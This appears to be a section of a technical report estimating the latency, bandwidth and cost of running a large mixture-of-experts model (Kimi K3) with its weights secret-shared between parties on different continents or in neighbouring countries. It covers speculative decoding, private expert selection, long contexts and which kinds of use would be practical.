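The user's device is the natural place to run the draft model, because the user sees the text anyway. But the user can then read the draft model's weights. A draft model trained to imitate the secret model reveals some of the secret model's behaviour, so the developer has to be willing to publish it. If one of the holders runs the draft model instead, the weights can stay with that holder, but the holder and its government can read every prompt and answer.

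The user also sees the large model's probabilities for only one token per pass, which helps someone training a copy of the model less than seeing them for every token would.

The number of accepted tokens can leak information about the prompt. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) describes how patterns of right and wrong guesses can expose private user inputs, and *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) also lists acceptance patterns as a side channel. The parties holding the shares would see this pattern if they deleted the stored results for rejected tokens after each pass. Hiding the count would take extra work under MPC. The leak affects the user's privacy more than the secrecy of the weights.

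### The combined gain

Simpler functions reduce the rounds per pass, and speculative decoding reduces the passes per token, so the two gains multiply.

| Change | Reduction in rounds per token | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU instead of softmax and GELU | 1.15 to 2 times | retraining and a small loss of accuracy |
| Speculative decoding | 2 to 4 times | a readable draft model and more data per token |
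| Half the layers public | 2 times | half the layers' weights are no longer secret |
| Half the layers removed | 2 times | a large loss of accuracy |

The first two rows give a combined factor of about 2.3 to 8. A developer who already uses an efficient protocol is more likely to get the lower end, and 3 to 5 is reasonable to expect with a good draft model. Making half the layers public would double the factor.

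These factors apply to a lone user. For large batches, speculative decoding can reduce the system's total output. With eight drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 75%, the holders process nine positions to get an average of 3.7 tokens, so they send about 2.4 times as much data per token as they would without speculation. A busy service on a bandwidth-bound link would do better to turn speculation off and fill its batches with more users.

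## An estimate for a frontier model with shares on different continents

If a frontier-size model were split between distant continents using today's protocols, a single user would wait about 15 minutes per token with FSS and about 80 minutes with conversion-based sharing. Both figures are estimates, because published tests cover only much smaller models.

Das and colleagues found that the largest model to run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. One system ran a model with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. Another ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of it.

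They also projected how long larger models would take by extending the trend in each system's results. PUMA, in which no single server can read the weights, would take about 27 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours for one with 405 billion. Those times are for ordinary processors on a fast local network, so they include almost no delay from distance. In one check of the method, a trend fitted to *Sigma*'s three smaller models predicted its time for the 13-billion-weight model to within 7.7%, but the 405-billion-weight projection is for a model 31 times as large as the largest one measured.

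### The assumptions

Leading closed models don't publish their layer counts, so this estimate uses Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, the model has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers and represents each token as a vector of 7,168 numbers. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Nearly every layer has 896 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through 16 of them, plus two more that every token uses. As a result, each token uses only 104 billion of the weights.

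The other assumptions are:

- Two semi-honest holders run the model, with a separate dealer if they use FSS.
- A layer takes 38 round trips with FSS or 210 with conversion-based sharing, the numbers implied by the BERT timings.
- The round-trip time is 250 milliseconds between continents, 10 between neighbouring countries and 0.1 inside a building. Seo and colleagues measured about 250 between Seoul and Stockholm.
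- Each pass produces one token.
- Computing, sending data and choosing experts take no time. The later parts of the estimate relax this.

The wait is then a single multiplication:

**wait per token = layers × round trips per layer × RTT**

For a model with 80 layers, which is common for large models, FSS gives 80 × 38 × 0.25 = 760 seconds. K3 has a few more layers.

| Model and placement | RTT | FSS | Conversion-based |
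| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 layers, different continents | 250 ms | 760 s | 4,200 s |
| Kimi K3, different continents | 250 ms | 884 s | 4,883 s |
| Kimi K3, neighbouring countries | 10 ms | 35 s | 195 s |
| Kimi K3, one building | 0.1 ms | 0.35 s | 2.0 s |

K3's layers differ from BERT's in ways that could both lower and raise the number of rounds. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention with a kind that takes less computation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that these layers keep a fixed-size memory and update it as they process tokens, instead of comparing each new token with every earlier one. Avoiding a softmax over the whole context would save up to 8,000 rounds per token with conversion-based sharing. But every K3 layer also uses an attention score to choose which earlier layers to draw on. If that takes an ordinary softmax, it could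 add up to 10,000 rounds. The two changes might roughly cancel out.

### How many exchanges a fast answer allows

At an RTT of 250 milliseconds, a protocol with one exchange per token could produce at most four tokens per second for each user. Producing one token per second would allow at most four exchanges per token, or one for every 23 layers, while FSS needs about 3,500.

Servers in neighbouring countries could complete at most 100 exchanges per second, or roughly one per layer. Servers in the same building could complete up to 10,000, which is enough for FSS but not for conversion-based sharing.

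No plausible improvement to FSS will shrink 3,500 round trips to four. FHE with a shared decryption key needs only about one exchange per token, but the computation would be enormous. Bel-0 takes about 0.6 seconds per token for 8 billion weights on eight GPUs. K3 has 350 times as many weights, and a server that can't see which experts are active would have to run them all. If the computation time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a token would take about 210 seconds on the same GPUs, not counting the extra computation that encrypting the weights would require.

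More GPUs would shorten that time, though. At 100 bytes per encrypted weight, K3 would fill 280 TB, the memory of about 187 servers like Bel-0's. If they could divide the work perfectly, the time would fall from 210 seconds to about one. Encrypting the weights too would make the same work take longer, but how much longer is very uncertain.

### The data behind each token

The volume of data depends on the protocol and the shape of the model. The message totals that Gupta and colleagues report for a 128-token pass work out to 96 MB per token for Llama 2 7B and 151 MB for the 13-billion-weight version. Dividing each figure by the number of layers and the length of the token's vector gives almost the same result:

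**96.5 MB ÷ (32 × 4,096) ≈ 736 bytes**

**151 MB ÷ (40 × 5,120) ≈ 737 bytes**

At that rate, K3 would need 93 × 7,168 × 737 bytes, or about 0.49 GB, per token. The same rule gives 0.48 GB for Llama 2 70B. Das and colleagues project 58 GB for a model of that size. They label this as the figure for one token, but the underlying measurements cover 128 tokens, so it works out to 0.45 GB per token.

K3's experts raise the figure because the 18 that process a token together produce about 55,000 intermediate numbers per layer, compared with about 19,000 in a Llama-style layer of the same width. Gupta and colleagues' results imply about 33 bytes of messages for each number that goes through the nonlinear function. If the two matrix products and the multiplication around that function require about as much communication, the extra numbers add 0.44 GB. The total is about 0.93 GB per token, rounded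 to 1 GB for the rest of the estimate.

FSS also needs keys. Excluding the reusable part for the weights, *Sigma*'s keys are about 18 times as large as its messages for both sizes of Llama 2. K3 would therefore use up about 18 GB of keys per token.

If the dealer put a machine next to each holder to avoid sending these keys across a border, either country's government could seize the mask and the masked weights together.

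### How many queries keep the link busy

Sending 1 GB takes 0.02 seconds at 50 GB per second, the fastest link that Huang and colleagues modelled. The link would be idle almost all the time for a single user. To find the batch size at which it spends as long sending as waiting:

**batch size = wait per token × bandwidth ÷ data per token**

For FSS between continents, this is 884 × 50 ÷ 1, or about 44,000 queries. Each user would then wait almost half an hour per token, and the whole system would produce 25 tokens per second. Larger batches could at most double this rate, because a 50 GB per second link can carry the data for only 50 tokens per second, or 4.3 million a day. That total is shared among all users and includes the tokens in their prompts. If both directions can run at full speed at once, the limit is closer to 100 tokens per second.

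With the shares in neighbouring countries, about 1,800 queries give the same output, with a much shorter wait. Seo and colleagues used a connection between Seoul and Stockholm that carried 15 MB per second. On a similar connection, sending the data for each token would take 67 seconds, and 13 queries would fill the link.

The GPUs would probably sit idle some of the time even when the link is full. With 64-bit shares, each holder stores 22.4 TB, which takes about 120 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Interpolating between Das and colleagues' projections for *Sigma* gives about 1.2 seconds of work per token on one older A6000 GPU per holder. Even if the newer GPUs were no faster, it would take about 90,000 queries to keep 120 of them working for as long as they wait.

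This assumes that each holder's GPUs work together efficiently, which is hard with a model of this size. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control on MoE Inference* (2026) simulated K3 on ordinary clusters without any cryptography and found that communication between the GPUs took an average of 89.4% of the time across 192 configurations.

### The bill for a million tokens

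The table applies Huang and colleagues' price of 2 cents per gigabyte to K3. The figure for conversion-based sharing assumes it sends four times as much data as FSS sends online, roughly the ratio for BERT-Base.

| Protocol | Data per token | Transfer cost per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FSS, online phase only | 1 GB | $20,000 |
| FSS, including keys | 19 GB | $380,000 |
| Conversion-based, including preparation | 4 GB | $80,000 |

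ApX ML's *Kimi K3* lists an ordinary price of $15 per million output tokens. The transfer charges alone would be about 1,300 to 25,000 times that price, depending on the row. Conversion-based sharing, which needs no FSS keys, might suit a service that can tolerate an even longer wait.

Paying by the gigabyte is a poor deal at this scale. If the only charge were $85 an hour for the port on a 50 GB per second link, using the link at full capacity would reduce the online cost to about $470 per million tokens. A private cable between continents would cost much more than the port, but a developer with steady demand should still compare its cost with per-gigabyte pricing.

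### Choosing experts without revealing the choice

The estimate so far leaves out the time needed to choose experts. Under MPC, the holders have to find the 16 highest of 896 secret scores in each of 92 layers, then use the weights of the corresponding experts.

The holders can find them with a sorting network, a fixed pattern of comparisons. They sort the scores in groups of 16, then merge the groups in pairs, keeping the best 16 each time. This takes 36 levels of comparisons. At nine rounds per level, conversion-based sharing would need 324 rounds, more than the rest of the layer needs. With FSS, each level takes two one-way trips, so the wait per token with shares on different continents would rise from 15 to 29 minutes.

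The holders could instead compare all pairs of scores in parallel and count how many others each score exceeds. That takes only a few rounds but requires about 401,000 comparisons per layer. With FSS keys of 700 bytes, each token would use another 26 GB of keys. *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing* also describes a selection method with a constant number of rounds, but for choosing between whole models.

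The holders could then reveal which experts the model selected. The weights would stay hidden, and the holders would compute only with the experts they need. But *SecMoE* (2026), a two-party system for mixture-of-experts models, warns that a server that sees which weight matrices the model uses learns private information about the user's tokens. With 92 layers, the holders would see 1,472 expert choices for every token. A developer who cares only about protecting the weights might accept this, but many users wouldn't.

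Hiding the choice is expensive. There are two straightforward ways:

- **Run every expert and discard the unwanted results.** This raises the data for a token from 1 GB to about 34 GB, and the holders have to use all 2.8 trillion weights instead of 104 billion.
- **Fetch the chosen experts secretly and run only those.** *SecMoE* does this, but there the server can read the weights. *SecureRouter* (2026) fetches whole models in a similar way. If the weights are shared, the holders must put a new mask on everything they fetch, or they could recognise it. Each of K3's experts has 33 million weights, so 16 experts in 92 layers come to about 390 GB per holder for every token.

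Running everything is therefore the cheaper of the two for shared weights, although it looks more wasteful.

Large batches would help. A batch of 1,000 tokens requires 16,000 expert choices per layer, an average of about 18 per expert. If every expert always processed 36 tokens, padded with dummies if necessary, the holders would learn nothing from the counts and would do only about twice the necessary work. They would still have to move each token to its expert secretly, which adds rounds and data, and an unusually popular expert could be chosen for more than 36 tokens.

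### Long contexts

K3 accepts up to about a million tokens of context. A longer context adds relatively few rounds, because only the 24 layers with full attention need a longer tournament to find the maximum. With FSS, increasing the context from 128 to 100,000 tokens adds about one minute to the 15-minute wait.

The amount of data is a much bigger problem. Gupta and colleagues' softmax sends about 107 bytes per attention score. K3 has 96 attention heads in each of the 24 layers, so every token already in the context adds about 0.25 MB to the data sent to generate the next token. At about 4,000 tokens, the context requires as much data as the rest of the model. At 100,000 tokens, it adds 25 GB for each new token, and at a million, about 250 GB.

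Reading a long prompt is worse still, because each token has to be compared with all the earlier ones. A 1,000-token prompt takes about 1.1 TB of messages, a 10,000-token prompt 22 TB, and a 100,000-token prompt 1,300 TB, which would occupy a 50 GB per second link for more than seven hours.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row in the table is a variation on the FSS estimate for K3 between continents. The data figures count messages sent in the online phase, except in the conversion-based row, which also includes preparation. One row uses 47 round trips per layer, the number implied by *Sigma*'s long-distance test.

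| Change | Wait per token | Data per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 min | 1 GB |
| Conversion-based sharing | 81 min | 4 GB |
| 47 round trips per layer | 18 min | 1 GB |
| Sorting to choose experts, choice revealed | 29 min | about 1 GB |
| Sorting to choose experts, all experts run | 29 min | 34 GB |
| 100,000 tokens of context | 16 min | 26 GB |
| Speculative decoding, 3.7 tokens per pass | 4 min | 2.4 GB |
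| Virginia–London, 79 ms | 4.7 min | 1 GB |
| Neighbouring countries, 10 ms | 35 s | 1 GB |
| Neighbouring countries and speculative decoding | 10 s | 2.4 GB |

Moving the holders to neighbouring countries shortens the wait more than any other change. The number of rounds per layer is uncertain, but even if the estimate were off by a factor of four, each token would still take several minutes with the holders on different continents.

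### What each kind of use would be like

The next table gives the network delay for complete answers with FSS, using the basic estimate without speculative decoding.

| Use | Different continents | Neighbouring countries | One building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat reply, 300 tokens | 3.1 days | 2.9 hours | 1.8 min |
| Agent task, 10,000 tokens in sequence | 102 days | 4.1 days | 59 min |
| Overnight batch, 40 tokens per document | 9.8 hours | 24 min | 14 s |
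| One-token judgement | 15 min | 35 s | 0.35 s |

**Live chat** would not work between continents, because even speculative decoding would only cut the wait for a reply from three days to about 20 hours. Between neighbouring countries, a reply would still take about 50 minutes, which is more like exchanging emails. Chat would be realistic only if all the shares were in one building and the computation were fast enough.

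Agents are a worse fit because they plan, use a tool, read the result and plan again, so they have to generate most of their tokens one after another. Running many agents at once would raise the total output but wouldn't finish any single task sooner. An agent that reads a lot and writes little would do better, because the holders can process everything a tool returns in one pass. Between neighbouring countries with speculative decoding, a 10,000-token task would take a little over a day, which might be acceptable for a few valuable jobs.

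**Overnight batches** can work if the answers are short. Suppose a company has 12 hours to process 1,000-token documents and wants a 40-token answer about each. The rounds take 9.8 hours regardless of the number of documents. A 50 GB per second link could then handle about 340 documents if the holders send data and wait at separate times, or up to 1,800 if they split the documents into groups and send one group's data while another waits. Each document would cost about $23 in transfer charges for the online phase, plus several hundred dollars for the FSS keys. The same job would cost less than a cent per document at K3's ordinary price.

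**Rare high-stakes queries** suit this setup best. A ministry might want a yes-or-no judgement on a confidential 10,000-token document. The communication rounds would take 15 minutes, and transferring the data would take another seven or eight. The online transfer would cost about $450, and the keys perhaps $8,000. This is slower and more expensive than an ordinary query, but reasonable next to the time and cost of a meeting of experts.

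The model would have to give its judgement without much reasoning, though. Frontier models usually do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would add 51 days with shares on different continents, or two days with shares in neighbouring countries. A smaller model that can reason at length in a single secure datacenter might well give a better answer.

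### Is it worth doing at all?

Several problems besides the waiting time make intercontinental sharing look impractical. Each holder would need a cluster of about 120 GPUs, most of which would be idle. Even over a very fast link, the system would produce only a few million tokens a day, at hundreds or thousands of times the usual price. These estimates assume semi-honest holders, so protection against cheating would add to the cost. Faster chips would barely shorten the wait, so the system would fall further behind ordinary services every year.

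A slow system may be worth accepting if several governments refuse to let any one of them hold a powerful model, since the alternative may be that nobody runs it. Sharing the weights also gives a veto to every holder whose share is needed, because the model can't produce a token unless they all take part. If the owners consider the model dangerous, that veto could matter more to them than speed, and low output would also limit the harm a misused system could do. A slow system could still do useful work that needs answers of only a few tokens, such as screening documents, scoring proposals and checking another model's work.

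The second argument holds for a small number of short, valuable queries, but it doesn't require different continents. Neighbouring countries can also give each government a veto, with waits about 25 times shorter. Longer distances make sense only if no suitable pair of neighbours is politically independent enough. In that case, a developer should probably consider FHE with a shared key first.
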